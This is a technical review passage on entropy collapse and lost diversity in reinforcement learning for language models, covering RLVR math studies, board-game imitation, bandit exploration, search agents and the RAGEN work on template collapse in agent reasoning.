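Verma's *What Broke & Why* describes the fall in entropy during reinforcement learning as a feedback loop. Training raises the probability of successful attempts, which concentrates the policy. The model then explores less and finds fewer new successes, so training reinforces a narrower set of behaviors.

Rewarding success doesn't always lower entropy, though. Cui and colleagues derived a relation in 2025 that Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, restate as

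ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log pᵢ, pᵢAᵢ),

where η is the step size and Aᵢ is the reward minus the average. Entropy falls when likely options tend to earn above-average rewards. In the tower example, the covariance is about 0.032, so a step of size 1 lowers entropy by roughly 0.032 nats. If only the option with probability 0.2 had been correct, every change in score would have the opposite sign and entropy would rise by the same amount. Entropy usually falls in practice because a pretrained model's likely tokens are usually good ones.

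*UloRL* (2025) attributes much of the decline in entropy to tokens in correct attempts that the model already predicts with high confidence. Leaving these tokens out of training raised entropy in all three models tested. Strategies seldom diverge at a token that is nearly certain, so much of the usual decline may have little to do with strategy.

Other interventions also act on tokens. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Clip-Higher lets a single update increase the probability of unlikely tokens by more, while Clip-Cov and KL-Cov limit updates to the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that a higher sampling temperature only postpones the decline in entropy, and that some methods that focus on high-entropy tokens control entropy unreliably.

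Yu and colleagues found that entropy was a poor guide to accuracy. Of the six methods they compared, Clip-Cov, which is designed to preserve entropy, had the highest average accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as responses reached the length limit and the model stopped giving answers in the required format.

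Yue and colleagues tested whether lost entropy explains why the trained model solves a narrower range of problems. They raised its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which meant an increase from 0.22 to about 0.47 on AMC23, a set of competition problems. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Evidently, extra randomness at each token doesn't bring back solutions that training has made unlikely as a whole. Finding out which strategies disappeared would require sorting the correct traces by strategy.

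### Training on one problem

Yiping Wang and colleagues tried the narrowest version of this training, which uses a single problem, in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025). Chen and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that RLVR can improve performance with an extremely small training signal.

Part of that improvement may come from learning the answer format rather than from better reasoning. A typical mathematics checker looks for the final answer inside a box, so a model that reasons correctly but puts its answer elsewhere fails the check. Training on even one problem can teach the model to use the box. When Chen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any of its boxed expressions matched the answer, the starting model's scores rose on every benchmark. They attribute part of the gains from short RLVR runs to better instruction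 following.

Training on one problem is a useful extreme case for studying variety. The model can earn full reward indefinitely by repeating one passing solution, and any effect on other problems is a side effect. Song and colleagues' finding suggests that a loss of variety could spread from the training problem to others. But GRPO provides little training signal once the model solves its one problem nearly every time, which could limit that loss. Nobody appears to have counted correct strategies before and after such training, so which effect dominates is an open question.

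### Remedies and what they cost

Three of the proposed remedies have been compared with both the starting model and ordinary GRPO. The table gives changes from the starting model in percentage points.

| Remedy | One attempt, GRPO | One attempt, remedy | k attempts, GRPO | k attempts, remedy | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gating solved problems (Chen and colleagues) | +13.0 | +11.1 | −3.2 | +0.4 | 256 |
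| Differential smoothing (Gai and colleagues) | +9.5 | +12.7 | −3.8 | +1.6 | 8,192 |
| Evolution strategies (Ba and colleagues) | +3.0 | +1.8 | −1.6 | +1.8 | 32 |

The rows use different models and tests, so we can't use them to rank the remedies. In each row, though, GRPO scores lower than the starting model when given many attempts, while the remedy scores higher.

Gating changes which problems the model learns from. Chen and colleagues use a problem's successes in eight rollouts to estimate how much a small increase in its success rate would raise pass@k. When k is 16, a problem with no successes gets a weight of 6.0, one success gets 2.1, two get 0.7, three get 0.2, and four or more get zero. The method also reduces the weight of correct attempts to 0.3, a technique from earlier work called W-RF.

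The row in the table is for MATH-500. On OlympiadBench, gating reached 37.1% on one attempt, compared with 39.6% for GRPO, and matched the starting model's 78.5% on 256 attempts. W-RF alone, stopped after 5 epochs instead of 20, achieved much of this benefit with less computation, scoring 36.3% on one attempt and 77.4% on 256. Gating also saves less computation than it seems to, because the model still has to attempt each problem before the software can discard it.

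Differential smoothing aims to preserve variety by changing the reward. Gai and colleagues found that the more obvious approach, adding an entropy bonus everywhere, helps only on problems with many solutions. The bonus raised pass@8 by 3.4% on Countdown, an arithmetic game with an average of 15.7 correct solutions, but lowered it by 9% on logic puzzles with an average of 1.5. It also encourages unlikely errors, because it rewards every unlikely answer.

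Gai and colleagues add −γ log π to the reward for correct attempts, so less likely attempts earn a larger bonus, and subtract the same term for incorrect ones. If the bonus uses the reference policy's probabilities, the KL-penalized objective changes odds of 5 to 3 between two correct strategies to (5/3)^(1 − γ/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The odds fall to about 1.3 to 1 when γ is half of β, and are even when γ equals β. On mathematics benchmarks, the method beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points with one attempt and by 0.5 to 6.7 points with 64. The method needs a carefully chosen γ, because a value above β would make rare correct strategies more common than the usual ones.

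GX-Chen and colleagues make a similar correction with a different method, MARA. It picks a correct answer that is likely under the reference policy and raises the rewards of less likely correct answers until the objective gives them all equal probability. For casework in the tower example, with β = 0.1, the required bonus is 0.1 × ln(5/3), or about 0.05. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes keeping the reward unchanged and replacing the usual KL penalty with a different measure of distance.

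Song and colleagues reward variety in final answers, which software can easily count. One version gives a bonus to answers that have rarely appeared during training, and another penalizes answers that repeat within a group. The bonus alone helped the models solve more training problems but did not reliably improve test results, perhaps because it kept rewarding them for returning to answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus, so that frequent answers were penalized, fixed this.

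The penalty for repetition produced the most variety at the end of training, but the model solved fewer training problems along the way. The added variety was confined to wrong answers. In groups of eight attempts at unsolved problems, the average number of distinct answers rose from 4.8 under GRPO to 5.4 with the penalty. On solved problems it stayed at 2.3. This is expected, since the nine-cube strategy and casework both end in 1,260, and a bonus that depends only on the answer is the same for both.

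Evolution strategies train a model without a policy gradient. They add random noise to the model's weights to make many slightly altered copies, score each copy's attempts, and move the weights toward the copies that scored well. Ba and colleagues compared this method with GRPO at equal computation, training three models on GSM8K and testing them on six tasks. In 15 of 18 comparisons, the GRPO-trained model scored below the starting model at both 16 and 32 attempts. Evolution strategies had the highest average at 32 attempts for all three models.

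Two of the six tasks are multiple-choice tests, on which a model can raise its pass@32 just by spreading its guesses. Without those two, evolution strategies still gave the highest pass@32 for all three models, about 0.4 to 1.4 points above the starting model. They improved single-attempt accuracy less than GRPO did for the two smaller models. For the largest, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they lowered it from 60.1% to 59.6%, while GRPO raised it to 61.0%.

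## Imitation and reinforcement in games, bandits and search

In a small board game, a solver can list every optimal move in a position, so experimenters can see which optimal moves a model has stopped using. A mathematics checker can confirm that a solution is correct, but it can't list the other correct solutions a model might have found. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* uses small board games to study two possible causes of narrowing: imitating a single demonstrated move, and reasoning in text before moving.

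### One good move or all of them

The study uses ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants. One has 15 cells, another uses the 12 corners of two joined cubes, and in the last, players try to claim the four corners of a square on a five-by-five board. The experimenters fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on positions that a solver had labeled with their optimal moves. (On the five-by-five board, the solver looked only four moves ahead, so its labels there are estimates.)

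The training datasets differed in whether they showed only one optimal move for each position or all of them, and in whether they included a reasoning trace before each move. Every dataset had the same number of examples, so a position with three optimal moves normally appeared three times in each, with either one move repeated or three different moves.

The experimenters then chose 200 positions per game, half of them from the training data, and sampled eight moves in each. They tested the starting model, the models trained on one move per position and the models trained on all optimal moves, each with and without reasoning. Three kinds of model, four games and two sets of positions gave 24 comparisons between reasoning and answering directly. Reasoning lowered the entropy of the moves in 21 of them. In the other three, play was almost deterministic with or without reasoning.

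Reasoning substantially improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe. In the three variants, it made little difference or made play worse, so better play can't explain the loss of variety there. The starting model lost the most variety when it reasoned. It is also the cleanest comparison, because its weights were the same with and without reasoning, while the fine-tuned models that reasoned had learned from different data from those that answered directly.

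Training on one move per position raised accuracy but nearly eliminated variety, especially in the models that reasoned. Models that reasoned and were trained on all optimal moves were about as accurate on familiar positions and kept much more variety. This was the only combination that produced play that was both fairly accurate and fairly varied. Without reasoning, models trained on all optimal moves were often less accurate.

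Each trace in the training data followed a template that went through every legal move, noted its consequences and ended with the full set of optimal moves. The trace for a given position was presumably the same whichever move followed it. If so, the model learned to vary its moves without varying its reasoning. The experimenters measured only the moves, so we can't tell how varied the model's traces were after training.

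### How much variety accuracy allows

To allow for the variety that more accurate play loses simply by avoiding errors, the experimenters calculated an iso-accuracy entropy ceiling, the highest entropy that a policy of a given accuracy could have. Suppose a position has n legal moves, k of them optimal, and the model plays an optimal move with probability p. Entropy is highest when the model spreads p evenly over the optimal moves and the rest evenly over the others, which gives

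H_max = h(p) + p · log₂ k + (1 − p) · log₂(n − k),

where h(p) is the entropy of being right or wrong. The table applies this to a position with six legal moves, two of them optimal.

| Chance of an optimal move | Ceiling, in bits | Part from choosing among optimal moves |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2.58 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1.57 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In a position with two optimal moves, a model that always plays the same one has an entropy of zero, although perfect play allows up to 1 bit. When models were trained on one move per position, their entropy fell well below the maximum for perfect play within the first few passes through the data, often before they had become accurate. The entropy of models trained on all optimal moves stayed closer to that maximum.

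The ceiling is less informative at low accuracy because it includes variety that comes from errors. At 50% accuracy, 2 of the 2.5 bits in the table come from mixing right moves with wrong ones and from varying the wrong ones. A weak model that makes the same mistake every time would fall far below the ceiling without losing any good moves. Comparing models trained on one move with models trained on all optimal moves therefore gives better evidence that good options were lost, since some of those models were similarly accurate.

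Raising the temperature did little to restore the lost variety. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of complete games by 0.73 for the starting model, but by only 0.09 after training on one move per position. Raising it further to 1.3 added another 0.48 for the starting model and 0.06 for the trained one. We would expect this if training had made the preferred move score far higher than its alternatives.

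Play can also become narrower without any training. The experimenters used GEPA, a program that improves prompts by trial and error, to find a better prompt for the starting model. In 200 games against a simple rule-based opponent, the number of distinct games fell from 96 to 6. The new prompt made the model a stronger player, but its results got worse against an opponent that looks only one move ahead.

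### Whether reasoning narrows the choice of action

The experimenters suggest that the model starts with a slight preference for one move, and that each reasoning step strengthens this preference even when other moves are equally good. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tracks a model's uncertainty about its final answer during a trace, and reports a related pattern in which the model shifts abruptly from considering several answers to near certainty about one.

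This pattern alone wouldn't make repeated attempts more alike. If half the traces end in one move and half in another, the actions still have 1 bit of entropy. Reasoning narrows the choice of action only if different traces tend to end in the same move, as they apparently did in the board games.

Reasoning can narrow a model's choices, but this depends on the task. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-8B, the same model as in the board games, had to draw a number at random from a given set. With reasoning switched off, it produced only the number 42. Suppressing Olmo 3's reasoning made its summaries more varied, but not its answers to mathematics problems.

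These experiments all put a model in the same situation many times. An agent also needs to try different things during a long task, and researchers usually study this with bandit problems.

### Exploring in a bandit problem

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. Each arm pays a random reward with an unknown average, and the agent learns about an arm only by pulling it. If μ* is the average of the best arm and μₐ the average of the arm pulled at step t, the agent's regret after T steps is

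Regret = Σ (μ* − μₐ), summed over the T steps.

A greedy agent always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. It can get stuck on a mediocre arm if the best one happens to give low rewards at first.

The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, avoids this by giving a bonus to arms it has seldom tried. It pulls the arm with the highest value of

Q(a) + C · √(ln t / N(a)),

where Q(a) is the arm's average reward so far, N(a) is how often the agent has pulled it, and C sets the size of the bonus. Suppose that after 50 steps an agent has pulled arm A 48 times, with an average of 0.6, and arm B twice, with an average of 0.2. With C = 0.5, A scores 0.74 and B scores 0.90, so UCB tries B again. A greedy agent would stay with A.

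UCB always pulls the same arm given the same history, so its action entropy is zero, yet it tries every arm. An agent with low entropy in a single situation may therefore still explore over a whole task.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on bandits with up to 20 arms. At each of an episode's 50 steps, the model saw its previous actions and rewards, reasoned briefly and chose an arm. With ten arms, the smallest model had tried 40% of them on average by the end, and the two larger models had tried 65%. The models did nearly all of this exploration in the first ten steps, then mostly kept returning to the best arm they had found. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45%.

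The models tried more of the ten arms when they reasoned. Without reasoning, all three tried only about 25% of them. This is consistent with the board-game result, because coverage counts the different actions within one episode, while the board-game study compared separate choices in the same position. A model could reason its way to the same untried arm whenever it faced the same situation, which would raise its coverage and lower its entropy.

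The smallest model also had a frequency bias: it tended to repeat the most common action in its context, even if that action earned a low reward. Schmied and colleagues gave the models artificial histories that repeated one action up to 100 times in a row. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action as much as 96% of the time. The largest model did so only 14% of the time, but it still favored the best arm already tried.

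Better reasoning didn't reliably produce better choices. The experimenters asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. The model calculated the right arm 87% of the time, but in those cases it still chose the greedy arm 58% of the time and the right arm only 21%. A developer who read only the traces would overestimate how much this agent explores.

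A similar weakness has appeared in newer models. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) left models with 8 billion parameters out of its main experiments because they explored too little, though it limited the open models to 150 tokens of reasoning. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, argue that part of the problem is how software samples actions, because temperature adds variety token by token while an action is a whole sequence of tokens. Their method has the model propose several actions, scores each as a whole and samples among them. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, this raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 31.4% to 45.5% without any training. The model could evidently already generate useful actions that ordinary sampling seldom produced.

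### What training changes in a bandit agent

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train their models on bandit problems. The smallest model's coverage fell at first, then rose to 12 percentage points above its level before training. The model also repeated the most frequent action in short histories less often, 35% of the time instead of 70%. A bonus of 1 point for each arm the agent hadn't yet tried raised coverage further, from about 50% to 70%, and brought regret closer to UCB's.

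Imitation also worked. After the experimenters fine-tuned the smallest model on 32,000 episodes played by UCB, the model's regret was about as low as UCB's. UCB explores, so copying it taught the model to explore, even though UCB always responds to a given history in the same way.

Later results are less reassuring. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of training Qwen2.5 models on five-armed bandits: imitation of worked UCB calculations, reinforcement learning on the bandit's rewards, and reinforcement learning with a reward for picking the arm that UCB would pick. The models were trained for 50 steps and tested for 300. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model over 64 episodes. The last column counts episodes in which the agent never pulled the best arm after the halfway point.

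| Agent | Average reward | Greedy choices | Episodes abandoning the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0 |
| Imitation of UCB | 1.05 | 95.5% | 4 |
| Reinforcement, bandit rewards | 1.01 | 91.7% | 3 |
| Reinforcement, matching UCB | 1.05 | 97.0% | 6 |
| UCB itself | 1.04 | 95.4% | 3 |
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 98.3% | 16 |

All three trained agents earned more than the starting model, but they also became greedier and sometimes abandoned the best arm. The starting model never did, partly because it kept pulling bad arms. Greedy choices can be reasonable, since UCB makes them 95% of the time once it has learned which arm is best. The trained agents also abandoned the best arm in only a few episodes. Even the difference between 0 and 6 episodes out of 64 would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and the difference between 0 and 4 about 12%.

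The traces provide clearer evidence of what changed. Agents trained on the bandit's rewards converged on a template that usually compared the arms' averages and picked the highest. The agent rewarded for matching UCB wrote down an altered formula in 98% of its traces:

Q(a) + C · √(ln(N(a) + 1) / N(a)).

In the original formula, an arm's bonus grows while the agent pulls other arms, because t keeps increasing. In the altered one, the bonus depends only on how often the agent has pulled that arm, so it stays the same until the agent pulls the arm again. In the earlier example, arm A would score 0.74 and arm B only 0.57. As long as A's average reward stays at 0.6, its score never drops below 0.6, so the agent never tries B again.

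Chen and colleagues (not the group that studied overtraining) attribute this partly to the reward. Late in an episode, UCB nearly always makes the greedy choice, so an agent can earn most of the reward for matching UCB by being greedy. Even in the first 50 steps, UCB's choices were greedy 83% of the time. Good exploratory choices are rare, and training on the other choices can easily outweigh what the agent learns from them.

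Reinforcement learning thus increased exploration in one study and reduced it in the other. The starting models may explain much of the difference. Before training, the small Gemma model settled on a few arms too early, while the Qwen model kept pulling arms it had reason to avoid. Training moved both models toward behavior that earned more reward, though it may have overcorrected the Qwen model. The prompts also differed, with the Qwen models seeing a summary of each arm's results instead of a list of past actions.

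### Rewarding an agent for what it learns between attempts

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt separately, so a failed attempt gets no reward even if it reveals something useful. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, instead trained agents on sequences of up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the agent wrote a reflection that it could read during the next attempt. A success counted for 1 on the first attempt, 0.6 on the second and 0.36 on the third.

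Suppose an agent can either guess on each attempt, with a 30% chance of success, or spend its first attempt exploring and then succeed for certain on the second. A success on the first attempt earns a reward of 1, and the reward is multiplied by 0.6 for each later attempt. If only the first attempt counts, guessing earns 0.3 on average and exploring earns nothing. Over three attempts, ending at the first success, guessing earns an average of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.49 × 0.3 × 0.36, or about 0.48, while exploring earns 0.6.

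The experimenters tested this method with Qwen3-4B on Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes), MineSweeper and Webshop (a simulated online store). The table shows the share of tasks that it and the strongest ordinary reinforcement-learning method solved on the first attempt and within three attempts.

| Task | Starting model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Training across attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
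| Sokoban | 6.8% → 12.9% | 41.6% → 44.1% | 42.4% → 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 4.5% → 8.6% | 52.0% → 55.1% | 44.1% → 74.4% |
| Webshop | 1.4% → 2.3% | 73.4% → 75.2% | 67.8% → 89.1% |

Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hardly improved when given two extra attempts. Jiang and colleagues also measured the entropy of complete sequences of states and actions. It was highest for the starting model, though most of that model's varied sequences were failures. Entropy was lower after training across attempts, and lower still after ordinary reinforcement learning. The agents trained across attempts owe some of their advantage to learning from earlier mistakes, so more varied behavior doesn't explain all of it. All the agents ran with their long reasoning switched off, so these results only cover their actions.

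### The same search questions, two ways of training

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, compared imitation and reinforcement learning more directly. Their agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a single tool, which searched a collection of ten paragraphs and returned the best match. They trained one copy by imitation and another with GRPO on the same 200 questions. Half were comparison questions, which require two separate lookups. The others were bridge questions, such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent has to find the director's name before it can look up the nationality.

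The study extended pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T rounds of searching. More attempts can make up for bad luck, but if a question requires two searches in sequence, attempts limited to one search can succeed only by guessing. The table shows results with up to five searches on 100 new questions of each type.

| | Starting model | After reinforcement | After imitation |
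|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge questions, distinct query sequences in 64 attempts | 40.1 | 45.5 | 14.7 |
| Bridge questions, success on one attempt | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| Bridge questions solved within 64 attempts | 77 | 81 | 73 |
| Comparison questions, success on one attempt | 18.6% | 27.8% | 39.8% |
| Comparison questions solved within 64 attempts | 82 | 86 | 85 |

Imitation removed nearly two thirds of the variety in query sequences, while reinforcement learning slightly increased it. But imitation gave by far the best results on comparison questions with a single attempt.

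Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the agent can do, in contrast to what Yue and colleagues reported for mathematics. They base this mainly on the bridge questions. The starting model did slightly better with one attempt, but the trained agent overtook it at about four attempts and answered four more questions correctly with 64.

This evidence is weak. The trained agent solved five bridge questions that the starting model failed, and failed one that the starting model solved. If each of these six questions were equally likely to favor either agent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On mathematics problems, where the agents had no search tool and training should have made little difference, each agent solved three problems that the other failed. Some differences of this kind are therefore expected by chance.

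The result also depends on when training stopped. At step 850 of 1,000, the trained agent solved 78 bridge questions, only one more than the starting model. A variant that received a bonus for new search results also solved 78, although a hardware conflict ended its training early.

The bootstrap intervals that Zhai and colleagues report as further support are flawed because the method simulates new attempts from each question's observed success rate. A question with no successes can therefore never gain one, while a question with one success in 64 attempts has none in 37% of simulations. As a result, the interval for bridge questions solved after reinforcement learning is 74 to 80, which excludes the observed 81. The intervals for questions gained (2 to 8) and lost (1 to 5) overlap.

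Even a reliable difference at 64 attempts wouldn't show that the starting model can't solve those questions. If it solves a question on 1% of attempts, it will fail all 64 more than half the time.

### Longer tasks and limits on turns

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for an expansion. On four benchmarks, measured with PASS@(k,T), agents trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the starting models as the number of attempts grew, though the advantage depended on having enough turns. The table shows the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved within eight attempts, before and after training with GRPO.

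| Benchmark | Quarter of the turns, before | Quarter of the turns, after | All turns, before | All turns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (grid navigation) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL (function calls) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

Zhu and colleagues also put both versions of the model in identical situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 47% of situations in programming and 43% in FrozenLake. After they inserted a mistake, it chose the better action in about two thirds of situations. Training seems to have improved recovery from errors more than ordinary decisions, which would explain why the benefit disappears when there is no time to recover.

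Varying the turn limit during training reduced this dependence. In programming, success rose from 29.2% to 38.1% when the agent had a quarter of the turns, and from 59.0% to 61.2% when it had all of them. The agent trained under a single turn limit had evidently adapted to that limit. None of these measurements show whether the agent trained under varied limits solved tasks in more varied ways.

### What the comparison with imitation isolates

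The contrast between the two trained search agents is more convincing than the contrast with the starting model. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine bridge questions that the agent trained by imitation missed, and missed only one that the imitation agent solved. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, because both agents trained on the same questions.

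But the agents learned from data that differed in both amount and variety. The imitation data contained 200 demonstrations, one per question, which a script had built from annotations listing the relevant paragraphs. Each demonstration searched for the exact titles of those paragraphs and filled in the same few sentences of reasoning. Reinforcement learning used about 16,000 of the model's own attempts, eight per question in each of ten passes, and these were more varied.

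This makes the collapse to 14.7 query sequences unsurprising, since a model trained by imitation picks up the habits of its source. To isolate the effect of the learning signal, an experimenter could fine-tune a third copy on several of the model's own successful attempts at each question. If that copy kept most of the starting model's variety, the narrow demonstrations would have caused the collapse, not imitation itself. The board-game results support this explanation, because adding more good moves to the data preserved variety while the training method stayed the same.

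### Search queries are not reasoning

The count of query sequences is also an indirect measure of reasoning. Zhai and colleagues ignored capitalization and surrounding punctuation when comparing queries, but they counted queries with the same words in a different order as different. With only ten paragraphs to search, many such queries return the same text. The counts include failed attempts, so some of the variety may be unproductive searches. Conversely, two agents could send identical queries and draw different conclusions from the results.

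Zhai and colleagues measured how predictable the successful attempts of an agent trained by reinforcement learning were under the starting model. The agent's reasoning had a perplexity of 3.08, and its queries 2.07. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so higher means less predictable.) They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly changed how the agent uses what it finds. However, the ratio was almost the same for the agent trained by imitation, with perplexities of 3.93 for reasoning and 2.73 for queries. Free-form reasoning may simply be harder to predict than a short query that repeats names from the question.

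They also had each model answer questions using the other model's search results. Each of the four combinations of model and search results produced 10 to 12 correct answers from 77 or 81 questions, too small a difference to tell whether the improvement came from searching or reasoning.

Other studies of search agents found different effects of reinforcement learning on variety. In *KARL* (2026), training increased the number of different documents an agent retrieved over successive queries, although the agent wasn't rewarded for this. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two existing methods, AutoRefine and ReSeek, produced fewer unique queries as training went on. Its own method, which trains the agent to recognize when it lacks evidence, produced more. An agent that searches longer usually finds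 more documents, so such an increase can come from longer searching within one attempt, even if separate attempts don't differ more from each other.

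## Reasoning that stops responding to the task

An agent's reasoning may vary across attempts at a task yet contain nothing specific to that task. Counting distinct queries or moves doesn't detect this, because the counts compare attempts at the same task. Researchers first noticed the problem as repetition and only later distinguished it from a loss of variety.

### The echo trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, used reinforcement learning to train small agents on a two-armed bandit, Sokoban, FrozenLake and WebShop. In the bandit and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed. In the bandit task, the agent had to guess from the arms' names which one gave higher rewards. Before training, the agent linked "Dragon" with patience and strength in one trace, and reasoned in another that "Phoenix" probably gave higher rewards. After 150 steps, the sample traces were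 all versions of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", with no reason given. Wang and colleagues called this the echo trap, because training kept reinforcing phrases that the agent already used when it succeeded.

Dragon did have the higher average reward, 0.25 per pull compared with 0.15, so the agent had settled on the right answer. The sample traces are also all from the same question, so they show that the agent's reasoning became repetitive, but not whether it would have changed with a different question.

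One FrozenLake run used PPO, a policy-gradient method that trains a second network, called a critic, to predict rewards. The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task dropped at step 40, giving early warning of the collapse in average reward at step 90. When the experimenters trained only on the half of the tasks with the largest spread, the collapse didn't occur.

The average reasoning trace also became shorter over 200 steps, falling from 307 to 90 tokens in Sokoban and from 66 to 18 in the bandit. The reward did little to keep the reasoning sound. In one Sokoban game, an agent wrote that it needed to push the target, which can't move, but it still solved the puzzle and earned the reward.

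### Variety and dependence

Wang and colleagues returned to the problem in *RAGEN-2*, released in April 2026. They describe reasoning by two quantities, how much the traces vary for one input and how much they depend on the input. These are the two terms of the entropy identity given earlier. The input is everything in the context before the agent starts reasoning, including its own earlier turns. Each quantity can be high or low, which gives four regimes. The table illustrates them with invented traces for two Sokoban puzzles. Puzzle A requires pushing the box right, and puzzle B requires pushing it up.

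| Regime | Variety within a puzzle | Dependence on the puzzle | Two attempts at A | Two attempts at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | High | High | "Get left of the box and push." / "Two moves east will do it." | "Get below the box and push." / "The target is north of the box." |
| Template collapse | High | Low | "I'll plan a path to the target." / "The box has to reach its goal." | "The box has to reach its goal." / "I'll plan a path to the target." |
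| Compressed reasoning | Low | High | "Push right." / "Push right." | "Push up." / "Push up." |
| Low-entropy collapse | Low | Low | "Move the box." / "Move the box." | "Move the box." / "Move the box." |

The late bandit traces look like the bottom row, but one question isn't enough to judge whether they depend on the input. The 2025 experiments include an example of template collapse. Over three turns of a Sokoban game, a 7-billion-parameter agent planned to move "the box", then the "second box" and then the "last box" to the target. The board had only one box, so the changes in wording did not reflect the board.

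A developer who monitors entropy would notice a fall into either of the bottom two regimes but could miss a change from diverse reasoning to template collapse.

### Matching each trace to its task

*RAGEN-2* covers seven environments. Most of the results come from Sokoban, FrozenLake, Countdown and MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems on which each retry halves the reward. The other three are WebShop, a search task and a programming task. The main model was Qwen2.5-3B, trained for up to 400 steps with 16 attempts at each of 8 tasks per step. The experimenters also trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including one that reads images, and compared PPO with GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and Dr. GRPO.

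The experimenters tested for template collapse with the matching test described earlier, which a trace passes if its own prompt makes it more probable than any other prompt in the batch does. The test requires no new text, because the model only scores traces it has already written. *Understanding Reasoning Collapse in Multi-Turn Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Gui and colleagues, describes the test as retrieval, with the trace as the query and its source prompt as the document to find. The pass rate expected by chance falls as the batch grows, from 12.5% with 8 prompts to 1.56% with 64.

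A finer measure uses the size of the advantage. For a trace z written after prompt xᵢ, in a batch of P prompts, it is

log p(z | xᵢ) − log [(1/P) · Σⱼ p(z | xⱼ)].

Suppose there are four prompts, and a trace has a log-probability of −50 after its own prompt and −60 after each of the others. The second term is then about −51.4, so the difference is about 1.4 nats, or log 4. This is the measure's maximum with four prompts, because picking out one of four takes log 4 nats.

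Wang and colleagues usually divide the score by the length of the trace. If the trace in the example has 100 tokens, it scores 0.014 per token. If training shortens it to 50 tokens that identify the prompt equally well, the score doubles. Traces usually get shorter during training, so the per-token score can rise without the reasoning becoming more responsive. Counting how many traces pass avoids this problem.

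An agent can also pass a test of whether its reasoning matches its context by repeating itself. The context includes the agent's earlier reasoning, so a trace that copies a previous turn will be very probable in its own context. In one WebShop episode from the 2025 experiments, a small agent wrote the same sentence about beige pillows under $30 at turns 2, 3 and 9, while it clicked on a product, then on the color "beige latte", and later on black. The sentence would be easy to match to the agent's shopping request, but it didn't reflect what was on the page.

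### How well the measure tracks success

Wang and colleagues compared these measures with success rates in runs that varied the entropy bonus, the KL penalty and a filtering method described below. The best version of the mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success. Correlations for the entropy measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. In unfiltered training, the mutual-information measure fell before success did, while entropy rose.

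The correlation of 0.39 is moderate and may be due in large part to the filtering, which tended to raise both success and mutual information. A developer could therefore get an earlier warning by monitoring mutual information than by monitoring only success, but couldn't reliably predict from it which run would do best.

### Why equal rewards might cause it

The proposed cause lies in the training objective, which adds an entropy bonus to the reward and subtracts a KL penalty. For a task x, let A be an attempt's reward minus the average reward on that task. Let s be the gradient of the attempt's log-probability, which is the direction in which to change the weights to make that attempt more likely. The part of the update that comes from the reward is g = E[A · s], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

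‖g‖ ≤ √Var(R | x) · √E[‖s‖²].

With a pass/fail reward and a success rate of p, the first factor is √(p(1 − p)). It is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed, about 0.1 when 99% do, and zero when all the attempts succeed or all fail. The KL and entropy terms don't contain the reward, so they remain when this part of the update is zero.

Wang and colleagues argue that the KL and entropy terms then dominate and push the agent toward generic text. An entropy bonus makes traces more varied within each task, whether or not the variety is related to the task. They also prove that if a share α of an agent's traces comes from a template common to all tasks, mutual information falls to at most 1 − α of its previous value, so a template used half the time would remove at least half of it.

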